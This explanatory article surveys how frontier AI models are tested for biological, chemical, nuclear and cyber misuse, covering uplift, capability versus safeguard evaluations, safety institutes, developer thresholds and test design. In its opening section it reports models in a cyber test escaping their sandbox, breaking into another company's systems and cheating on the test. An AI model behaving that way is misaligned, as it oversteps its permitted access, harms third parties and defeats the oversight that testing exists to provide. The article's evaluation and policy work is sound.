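# Testing frontier AI models for biological, cyber and national-security misuse

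## What misuse testing is and who does it

Misuse testing checks whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone deliberately cause serious harm, and whether the protections around the model would stop them. It concentrates on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and on biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons and cyberattacks. Developers test their own models, government bodies in Britain and the United States test many of the same ones, and a few specialist firms and nonprofits work alongside them. The field is young. Britain opened the first state body for this work, the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. Three months later, the institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) described a science with "virtually no established standards of best practice".

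### The basic terms

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with a model's help. It differs from misalignment, where a model behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, gives the example of a model that obediently helps a malicious user, which is dangerous without being misaligned. The distinction is not always clear. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing an internal cyber test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Nobody had asked for the attack, so it was not misuse, but it drew on the same skills the test was meant to measure.

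Most of those skills are dual use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A model that finds flaws in software helps engineers repair them and criminals exploit them. Developers therefore cannot simply remove the skill, and testers cannot treat a high score in biology or coding as proof of danger. According to CSIS, a skill becomes dangerous when it weakens something that keeps a particular actor from causing a particular harm.

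Testers define uplift as how much better people do a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. The comparison matters because people can already find much hazardous information with a web search. In early trials, the UK AI Safety Institute found that search engines and models often gave users about the same level of information. Where models had an advantage, it was in coaching people and troubleshooting their mistakes, but the models of that time were often wrong and could leave a novice worse off. Uplift also depends on who gets the help. CSIS compares an actor's resources to a ladder with some rungs already in place, and a novice may be missing nearly all of them. A model that explains uranium enrichment doesn't give a novice centrifuges or uranium, but a state programme that already has both may lack only the expertise.

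An agent is a model combined with software, called a scaffold, that lets it work through many steps using tools such as a terminal or a web browser. The scaffold passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. Agents raise a different misuse concern from chatbots because they can do part of the work themselves instead of leaving it all to the person.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps it on its own servers, where it can watch for abuse and close accounts. Once an open-weight model is released, nobody can recall it, and users can remove its protections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with such models, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. The UK AI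 Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, put open models four to eight months behind closed ones. If that gap holds, a dangerous ability that first appears in a well-guarded closed model will probably appear within a year in an open one without dependable safeguards.

### What the model could do, and whether its protections hold

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, usually with some of its safeguards switched off. A safeguard evaluation measures how well the safeguards stop harmful use. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others are part of the system around it, such as filters that block dangerous questions or answers, monitoring of use, and controls on who may open an account. The British government has separated the two kinds of test from the start. Its *Introducing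 the AI Safety Institute* (2023) lists "dual-use capabilities" and "system safety and security" as separate priorities.

A single test cannot measure both what a model knows and how well its safeguards work. Suppose a tester asks the version of a model intended for public release a hundred questions about a dangerous procedure, and it refuses them all. The model scores zero either because it lacks the knowledge or because it has the knowledge and its refusals are working. The difference matters because refusals can fail. By late 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it had tested. Refusals could also be removed if someone stole the model's parameters or the developer later released them.

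To find out what a model can do when it does not refuse, testers need a different version of it. According to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers for both the version meant for release and a "helpful only" version, which follows instructions without the usual training to decline harmful ones. The institute also wants to switch the outer filters on and off and to train the model further itself. Developers frequently give government testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement from NIST, the US standards agency.

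Testing the stripped-down version has the opposite limitation. A high score shows that the ability exists, but not whether an attacker would need ten minutes or ten weeks to get the same help from the product on sale. The two results therefore have to be interpreted together. Weak safeguards are tolerable if the model can add little to what a malicious person could already do, but if it can add a lot, the case for releasing it depends entirely on the safeguards. So the first thing to check in any published result is which version of the model the testers had.

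Neither kind of test can prove that a dangerous capability or a weakness in the safeguards is absent. A capability score depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing budget. A more determined team might have got more out of the same model. Similarly, a safeguard that held against one team of attackers may fail against the next. The UK government warned at the outset that evaluations may neither find the limits of a model's capabilities nor assure anyone that its safeguards work.

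### Why these harms and not others

The first British list of dual-use concerns included persuasion and large-scale disinformation. Testers now share a shorter list, mainly because they focus on the most severe harms. The UK AI Security Institute says it focuses on chemical, biological and cyber misuse because of how large the harm could be in those areas.

Most ways of harming a great many people require a large organisation, which is hard to hide, but a few people can release a pathogen or a piece of malicious software that can spread widely. Such acts have been rare partly because few people have the training, and a model might replace that training. The UK AI Security Institute judges that some of the barriers that confined risky research to trained specialists are eroding.

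How much of an attack a model could carry out depends on the domain. A cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so an agent can in principle do most of it. Biological and chemical weapons require materials, equipment and hands-on skill. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, precision manufacturing and, in practice, a state, so CSIS thinks the nuclear risk is mainly that models could help governments that already have scientists and a civilian nuclear industry. Radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, don't require such an industry, but an attacker still has to obtain the material. The case for nuclear and radiological testing therefore rests more on how severe an attack would be than on how likely a model is to provide the help an attacker lacks.

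These subjects also share a need for secrecy, which affects who can test and what they can publish. Writing a good test requires sensitive knowledge of the obstacles a weapon-maker faces, and a set of questions with answers could serve as a partial manual. A developer could also use it to prepare a model for the test, which is one reason the UK AI Safety Institute kept the details of its methods confidential. The UK government argued that only governments can run evaluations on national-security matters. That claim is most convincing for nuclear weapons but too strong for cyber and much of biology and chemistry, where private firms build their own tests. In every domain, secrecy often leaves outsiders to judge a test from a thin description.

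### The testers

Developers are the first to test their models and have the most access to them. They can test a model while they are still training it, they know its quirks, and they publish their results in a system card, the document that accompanies a model's release. They also have a commercial interest in the outcome. In 2023 the UK government observed that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies, with no common standard of quality and no way for outsiders to verify the results. Most of the institutions in this field exist to provide those standards and independent checks.

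The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government's science and technology department. By late 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems. It is not a regulator, does not declare any system "safe", and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one.

Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), within the standards agency NIST. According to its web page, CAISSI's job is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

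Developers and governments use specialist evaluators for skills they lack or for a second opinion. SecureBio, a nonprofit, works on biological risk. Irregular, a security company, tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. METR, a nonprofit that began as ARC Evals, studies how long and complex a task an agent can finish unaided, and UK AISI has used its method to track progress on cyber tasks. Other firms work on single projects. In its early work, UK AISI drew on Trail of Bits for cyberattack skills and on Faculty AI for attempts to get round safeguards. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for chemistry risks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first benchmark from Scale AI's partnership with the US centre.

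Outside testers need the developer's consent to test a closed model before release. The developer also decides which version they get and for how long, which limits how independent their tests can be.

### From safety institutes to their present names

The British body opened as the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of an international summit at Bletchley Park, and made the government's Frontier AI Taskforce permanent. The US AI Safety Institute followed from an executive order that President Biden signed the same year. On 29 August 2024, the US institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the agreements as the first of their kind. The US institute planned to work closely with the British institute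 on suggesting safety improvements.

Both governments then dropped the word "safety". On 14 February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* ruled out work on bias or freedom of speech and added a team on criminal misuse. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, insisted that the institute's work would not change. That was largely true of weapons and cyber testing, which had been priorities from the beginning.

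In June 2025 the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* criticized "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security, but kept voluntary testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks and added assessments of adversaries' AI systems. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported having completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

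The latest name change followed an order of 29 September 2026 in which President Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). By 12 October news agencies were calling the centre CAISSI. Reports under any of the three American names come from one body with much the same testing task.

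The US centre's circumstances have changed more than its task. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

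### The order of the work

Sound testing follows roughly the same order whoever does it. It begins with a named harm and a threat model, which states who would cause the harm, how, and where an AI model would help. The UK AI Security Institute argues that without these, nobody can translate a test result into a statement about risk. Before testing, the developer or evaluator also writes down a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer will act. Ideally, they also decide then which results would count as crossing it.

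The testers then choose which tests to run. Sets of questions that software can grade are quick and cover many topics. Agent tasks, long sessions with human experts and trials that measure uplift in people are slower but closer to real use. UK AISI plans to start with the quick tests and move to the slower ones when a result looks worrying. The testers run the chosen tests on a version of the model with reduced protections. They or another team then attack the safeguards on the version meant for release.

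The last step is to decide whether to release the model, release it with stronger protections or to fewer people, or hold it back. Under the voluntary agreements in Britain and the United States, the developer makes that decision. It may not be final, because a new tool, further training or a newly discovered way round the safeguards can be reason to test the model again.

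## Naming the harm and setting the threshold

Frontier safety frameworks are documents in which developers name the severe harms they want to prevent, set capability thresholds for those harms, and describe what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. Lawmakers in California and the European Union have made such documents part of their AI rules.

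Parts of these frameworks are too general to test. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) opens with a commitment to "safely developing and deploying highly capable AI systems". No test could show that OpenAI had broken this commitment, because it doesn't specify a harm or who might cause it, and OpenAI decides what counts as safe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a much narrower threshold, which covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic commits to keeping a listed set of protections in place for such models. The wording is still loose in places, but a tester can start from it because it specifies the subject to test, the kind of user to consider and the protections that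 should be in place.

### The parts of a threshold

A complete threshold specifies an actor, a harm, a degree of help, a baseline for measuring that help, and an action the developer will take. A test can settle some of these but provides little evidence about others.

The actor in Anthropic's threshold is a person or group with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Testers can recruit people like that and watch them work with and without the model. Readers can then check whether a trial used suitable participants, since a trial on doctoral students would show little about the people Anthropic has in mind. However, the size of a "group" is left undefined, and thirty people with different skills can do much more than three.

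Testers cannot measure the harm directly, because that would mean letting volunteers build a weapon. They measure harmless proxies and infer the danger from those, and the inference can be wrong even when the measurement is good. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" in its plain meaning, without a numerical threshold. Under SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. This definition settles some arguments about which harms are in scope, but it does not make testing easier, because any casualty estimate still depends on assumptions about how the attack would go.

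The threshold uses the word "significantly" for the degree of help. A trial can show that people with the model completed twice as many steps as people without it, but whether that difference is significant is a judgment. Unless the company decides what counts as significant before it sees the result, no result can contradict its judgment.

Anthropic's threshold for novices has no stated baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the result. Suppose that novices complete 10 percent of a task with a search engine, 30 percent with last year's model and 40 percent with a new one. The new model adds 30 percentage points over the search engine but only 10 over last year's model. A developer that always compared its models with the latest tools could release a series of them, each adding a little, and never cross a threshold, even though novices had become four times as successful. A baseline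 fixed at one date prevents this. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021. In its separate threshold for new kinds of weapon, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023.

The action is a promise about the company's own conduct, so it is the part outsiders can most easily catch the company breaking. At the novice threshold, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These include automatic filters, called classifiers, and controls on which trusted users are exempt from them. Anthropic also guards the model against theft and pays outsiders who find ways around the filters. An auditor can check that these protections exist, and a safeguard evaluation can measure how well they work.

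Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to treat a model as having passed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. An inconclusive test therefore led to more protection. Version 3.4 has no such rule. Instead, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, in which it commits to discussing whether it believes it has crossed a threshold.

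### Five texts compared

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current on 2 December, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) dates from 17 April. OpenAI's Version 2 is a year older, but the company was still using its terms in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the framework's highest level for cyberattack.

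OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's announcement of Version 2, defines them in general terms, and the framework gives each a specific meaning in each category. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The one for harmful manipulation, as quoted in AI News' *DeepMind expands Frontier Safety Framework with new AI risk domains*, concerns models that could change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale in high-stakes situations.

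The other two texts come from public authorities. The safety and security chapter of the EU's 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) describes how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has summarised the chapter's steps. Signing the code is voluntary, whereas SB 53 is a statute that binds large developers.

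| Text | Categories | Threshold wording | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Version 3.4, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | New weapons: "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Known weapons: ASL-3 protections or better. New weapons: the same protections over more uses, and advice to policymakers |
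| OpenAI, Version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High: "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". Critical: "introduce unprecedented new pathways" | High: sufficient safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, Version 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; misalignment and automated AI research | Manipulation: "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" | Plans prepared in advance to reduce the risk when a model reaches the level |
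| *Code of Practice for GPAI*, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; others the developer identifies | No fixed capability level; the developer judges whether the risk is acceptable | Further protections and a new assessment, repeated until the risk is acceptable |
| SB 53, 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; loss of control | Weapons: "expert-level assistance" | The developer must publish its own framework and follow it |

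Chemical and biological weapons are the only misuse category in all five texts. All but Anthropic's cover cyberattacks. Google DeepMind, the EU and California include nuclear and radiological weapons, while OpenAI treats them as a research topic and is still developing threat models and tests for them. Whether a capability crosses a threshold therefore depends on who built the model. A model that is exceptionally good at hacking would trigger commitments under OpenAI's framework but none under Anthropic's policy, although Anthropic says it deals with legal requirements that go beyond the policy in separate documents.

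Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 specifies how capable a model must be before its developer has to act. Signatories of the Code identify a risk, analyse it and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add protections and repeat the process. They accept that their measures will often have to match "at least the state of the art". SB 53 also leaves the thresholds to the developer, but it makes the developer's own framework enforceable, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that words its threshold vaguely therefore has only a vague obligation under the law.

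Under all of the five, a developer whose model crosses a threshold must add protections or, in California, do whatever it has written down, but crossing the threshold does not by itself keep the model off the market. OpenAI's Critical level takes effect earliest of those in the table, requiring safeguards while the model is still in development. That makes sense for the most dangerous abilities, because a thief or an insider could misuse a model that the company never released.

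### A novice with a known threat, an expert with a new one

Both OpenAI and Anthropic distinguish help with known weapons from help with new ones. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help to create known threats. One way it can reach Critical is by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds make much the same distinction. Evidence that settles whether a model meets one threshold does little to settle whether it meets the other, even though the two look like steps on one scale.

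With a known threat, somebody has already done the science, but the novice lacks the training to use it. Testers know what success looks like, and they can find plenty of people with the right background and compare those who have the model with those who don't. The results may still be unclear. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it did not regard those passes as strong evidence that the risk was high (Anthropic, 2026). The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

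An expert team making a new weapon already has most of what a novice lacks. Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international universities. Such a team still needs one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace that specialist at every stage from design to use, for a weapon whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

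A high score on a knowledge test is weak evidence of that ability, because whoever wrote the test already knew the answers. A design for a new weapon can't be checked against known answers, and nobody should build the weapon to test it. There are also too few specialists for a large trial. The evidence will probably have to come from the model's performance on legitimate research problems and from specialists' judgments of its work. Experts can disagree about both much more than about a count of completed steps.

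Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) applied both thresholds to one model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model had extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry, and Anthropic kept it under ASL-3 protections. With those in place, the company rated the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible". It judged that the model could not yet help well-resourced teams make new weapons, and for that threat it listed only continued monitoring of capabilities as a protection. It still rated this risk slightly higher, as low "but with substantial uncertainty". The higher rating is consistent with that judgment, since the possible harm is far greater and Anthropic called the threat itself inherently uncertain.

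Stopping an expert team also takes stronger protections. For known weapons, Anthropic thinks developers should be able to argue that individuals and small teams could not reliably get around the safeguards. For new weapons, it thinks the safeguards should also stop well-funded and well-staffed attackers, probably with security close to RAND's Level 4, a standard meant to stop states from stealing a model. Anthropic recommends these protections to the whole industry but does not commit to them itself. It does commit to applying protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses.

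### What the companies have changed

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in opposite directions on manipulation. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, saying the framework covers only risks that meet a specific definition of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead handle persuasion through its terms of service, limits on use in political campaigns and lobbying, and monitoring of released models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unconvincing. The first version of the framework had a Critical level for content persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interests, and it is hard to see why that would not be severe. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Anthropic has never had one, and in 2025 it considered persuasion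 too poorly understood for a commitment.

Anthropic's list of misuse risks has become shorter. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and promised to keep assessing cyber operations without setting a threshold for them. The rewrite of February 2026 dropped radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyber operations. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, noted that the new policy gave no explanation. They suggested that Anthropic might now think these risks unlikely to end in catastrophe. That seems plausible for radiological weapons, but the lack of explanation is harder to accept for cyberattacks, given how quickly models have improved at them.

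Anthropic has substantively changed its threshold for new weapons twice. In Version 2.2, the threshold was substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) extended it to any threat actor, with expert-backed teams as the example, but raised the required harm to damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote the threshold to "better track the threat model of concern". It lowered the required harm to something comparable to COVID-19, which brings more weapons into scope, but raised the required help from significant assistance to replacing a scarce specialist, which brings in fewer models. In August, Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new wording leaves out every other way a model might help. He is right about the change in required help, but lowering the required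 harm made the threshold stricter, and the net effect depends on the model.

The latest revision of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework added another kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains. The company had already sharpened its critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest handling, according to an announcement it later updated (Google DeepMind, 2025). The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the tracked levels and a tougher security standard, and noted that this was the only version published without a press release.

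OpenAI is one of two companies that have also loosened their commitments. It used to rule out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium" risk. Since April 2025 it has been willing to release a high-risk model with adequate safeguards, and according to Fortune it would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI said it would publicly acknowledge any adjustment it made in response to a rival.

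Anthropic's change was larger. Until February 2026 it described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". Readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that commitment. Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If the careful ones stop and the others carry on, the least careful set the pace and the careful ones lose their influence. Anthropic added that it could not meet the most demanding standards alone. RAND describes its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it was unsure whether models had crossed, which weakened the public case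 for action.

Another reason, Williams and Freund report, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so could force very costly protections or a pause. They add that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote had long allowed Anthropic to relax its protections if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They first reacted negatively to the rewrite, but came to think that an honest statement of limits was better than a promise the company would not keep. They also note that Anthropic had kept all its existing protections.

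An appendix to Version 3.4 keeps some commitments to delay. If Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all its leading competitors can show that they have catastrophic risk under control, the company will hold back a "highly capable" model until it can meet a comparable standard. But "highly capable" is defined by the threshold for automated AI research, so a model that crossed only a weapons threshold would not trigger either commitment, though Anthropic says it might still pause.

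### Objections to named thresholds

A list of named harms draws attention away from the harms it leaves out. Mowshowitz called it odd, "even now", for Anthropic to leave cyberattacks out of its core threats. He understood the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough on their own but thought the company needed to deal with them anyway. One argument for a short list is that testers can study each harm properly while usage policies and ordinary monitoring deal with the rest. The EU Code's approach is better. Its signatories must always assess four named risks and also look for others that their models could pose to public health, safety or fundamental rights. Compliance with that open-ended duty is harder to check than with a named category, but companies have less excuse for ignoring a harm just because it isn't on the list.

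Vague wording is a more serious problem, because it affects the harms that are on the list. "Significantly", "meaningful" and "severe" all let the company that wants to release the model decide what counts. The online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes the related complaint that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI gives little indication of how sure it must be that its safeguards work. The same wording could apply whether a company requires 60 percent confidence or 99 percent.

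Anthropic at first set more exact requirements, then dropped some of them. Its first policy specified how much computing power testers should use for elicitation and required a sixfold safety buffer between a tested model and the threshold. In October 2024 it replaced both with general requirements, arguing that tests fixed in advance may miss new risks or give warnings too early, and that the science could not yet support a precise margin. In Version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic concedes that it cannot "presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

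I find this half convincing.

The point about science is fair, since a number written into a policy in 2024 would probably be wrong by 2026. But a company can instead write the number down before each round of testing, when it knows which tests it will run. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether the company changed what it meant by "significantly" after seeing the results.

The companies can also rewrite the thresholds whenever they like. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google DeepMind's framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. Williams and Freund make the same complaint about Anthropic, which sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They also fear that other companies will treat Anthropic's rewrite of its policy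 as permission to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

Defenders reply that revisions should follow evidence, and that a threshold nobody could change would soon be useless. Anthropic logs its revisions and publishes most new versions with the changes marked. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can use these records to apply the old and new wording to the same model. If the model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, the company should give a better explanation than that the new wording matches the threat more closely.

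The best argument for narrow promises is that people can tell when a company breaks them. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval between evaluations to six months so that testers would not have to rush.

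## Choosing tests and reading scores

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. Testers instead divide the attack into broad stages, such as planning, getting what the plan requires, making something that works, and using it. They ask where the actor in the threat model would probably get stuck and whether the AI could help there. Then they pick a harmless task that stands in for that help.

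The choice of which stage to test can matter more than the quality of the test. Suppose a route has three stages, and an unaided novice has a 90 percent chance of completing the first, a 5 percent chance of completing the second and a 50 percent chance of completing the third. If the stages are independent, the novice's chance of completing all three is just over 2 percent. A model that guarantees success at the first stage raises that chance only to 2.5 percent, while a model that raises the chance of success at the second stage to 50 percent raises it to more than 22 percent. Testers would therefore learn little about the overall risk from a test of the first stage, whether the score was high or low. Nobody has reliable numbers for real routes, so testers depend on specialists' judgment of where people get stuck.

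Evaluators call the ability they want to measure a construct, and a test has construct validity if it measures that ability. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to define the construct before they choose a test, and to explain why the chosen tasks represent it. The network has ten members, including Britain and the United States. NIST gives similar advice in AI 800-2, a draft guide to choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. It announced the draft in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NIST wants evaluators to document whether a benchmark measures the ability itself or only a proxy for it, according to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026).

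The test that is easiest to mark is often a poor proxy for the ability evaluators want to measure. A multiple-choice quiz on laboratory methods, for example, covers only part of the ability to coach a novice through a failed experiment, because a coach also has to work out what went wrong from a vague description. The network warns that automatic marking draws evaluators towards whatever software can score.

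### Types of test

In the cheapest tests, evaluators ask a model hundreds of short questions and software marks the answers. Multiple-choice questions are the simplest to mark, but a model that guesses among four options will get about a quarter of the questions right. For longer written answers, experts write a rubric, which sets out what an answer must contain to earn each mark. With a good rubric, graders can catch a plan that sounds fluent but omits a step a novice wouldn't know to add.

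In an agent task, the model uses tools in a test environment, and software usually checks the outcome, such as whether a program runs. In expert probing, a specialist questions the model freely and follows up on weak or surprising answers. Trials with people measure uplift directly. In November, NIST opened for comment its draft guidance on measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

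| Test | Cost | Realism | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Low, once somebody has written the questions | Low | Whether the model knows facts and can solve short problems |
| Long written answers | Moderate; experts write the rubrics and check the marking | Moderate | Whether its advice is complete and correct on paper |
| Agent tasks | Moderate to high; testers build environments and pay for long runs | High for work on computers, low for physical work | Whether the model can do the work itself |
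| Expert probing | High; few specialists are available | Fairly high, but it varies with the specialist | Where the model's help is deep, shallow or wrong |
| Trials with people | Highest; they can take months | Highest | Whether people accomplish more with the model |

UK AISI's plan to start with quick tests and move to slower ones after a worrying result saves money, but it works only if a model that could pass the slow tests would also do well on the quick ones. That is likely when both test written knowledge of the same subject. It is less certain for agents, which can look up a fact they don't know or find a fault by trial and error.

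### What a failed test is worth

A model that completes a task under fair conditions has the ability to do it, but one that fails may either lack the ability or have been tested in a way that didn't bring it out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on a model's ability but never an upper one. In their clearest example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a certain class of software flaw on a cybersecurity benchmark. When another team gave the same model a better scaffold, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

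A model can also fail before it reaches the part of the test that matters. UK AISI reported that one model could not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment because it got stuck in ordinary IT systems along the way. Its failure was therefore weak evidence about whether it could attack the equipment itself.

A model may pass a test by guessing or cheating. Even if it does neither, passing a test that stands in for a real task proves only that the model can do the stand-in. If a model answers 60 percent of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly, Barnett and Thiergart would expect it to score about the same on similar questions, but real attackers do not draw their tasks from a standard set.

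In misuse testing, a model's failure can be more informative than treating scores as lower bounds suggests, because testers only need to find what an attacker could get out of the model, not everything it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could assess this if they were better than attackers at eliciting a model's abilities, though they think current testing falls well short. That condition is plausible when the attacker is a novice with an ordinary subscription, but much less plausible when the attacker is a state or can retrain an open-weight model with no time pressure. How informative a failure is therefore depends on how hard the testers tried compared with the attacker in the threat model.

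### Bringing out a model's ability

The wording of a prompt can change a score. When CAISI (now CAISSI) tested a Chinese open-weight model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 5 to 10 percent higher on mathematics tests with a prompt format from the developer than without it. CAISI also reproduced two of the developer's published results before relying on its own, to check that it had set the model up properly.

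Safeguards can lower a score too. For its capability tests, CAISI had the outer filters on three American models switched off, but it left the refusals trained into every model in place. Users of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 can remove those refusals. The refusals probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's cyber scores, because the model refused none of the ten tasks CAISI used to check whether it would help develop attacks. In biology, the model declined some sensitive questions, so a capability test that leaves the refusals in place could miss knowledge that users could easily get by removing them.

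Repeated attempts matter because an attacker may need only one success. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time has a 64 percent chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts. But attempts are often not independent. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) distinguishes agents that always fail the same tasks from agents that fail unpredictably. Suppose one model always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while another solves every task half the time. Both average 50 percent. With five attempts at each task, the first model still solves half, but the second solves about 97 percent at least once. The Princeton researchers worry about the unpredictable agent because businesses can't rely on it. It is also the more dangerous of the two for misuse, if the attacker can tell which attempt worked and can tolerate the failures.

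Testers can also tune a prompt so closely to particular questions that the final score reflects those questions more than the model's ability. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests exploring with two to five items, tuning on 70 to 80 percent of the rest, and keeping 20 to 30 percent unseen for the final score. This leaves a test of 100 questions with only 20 or 30 for the final score. Over-tuning is still the safer mistake in this field, because it leads to unnecessary protections, while too little elicitation can hide a danger.

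### How much computing to allow

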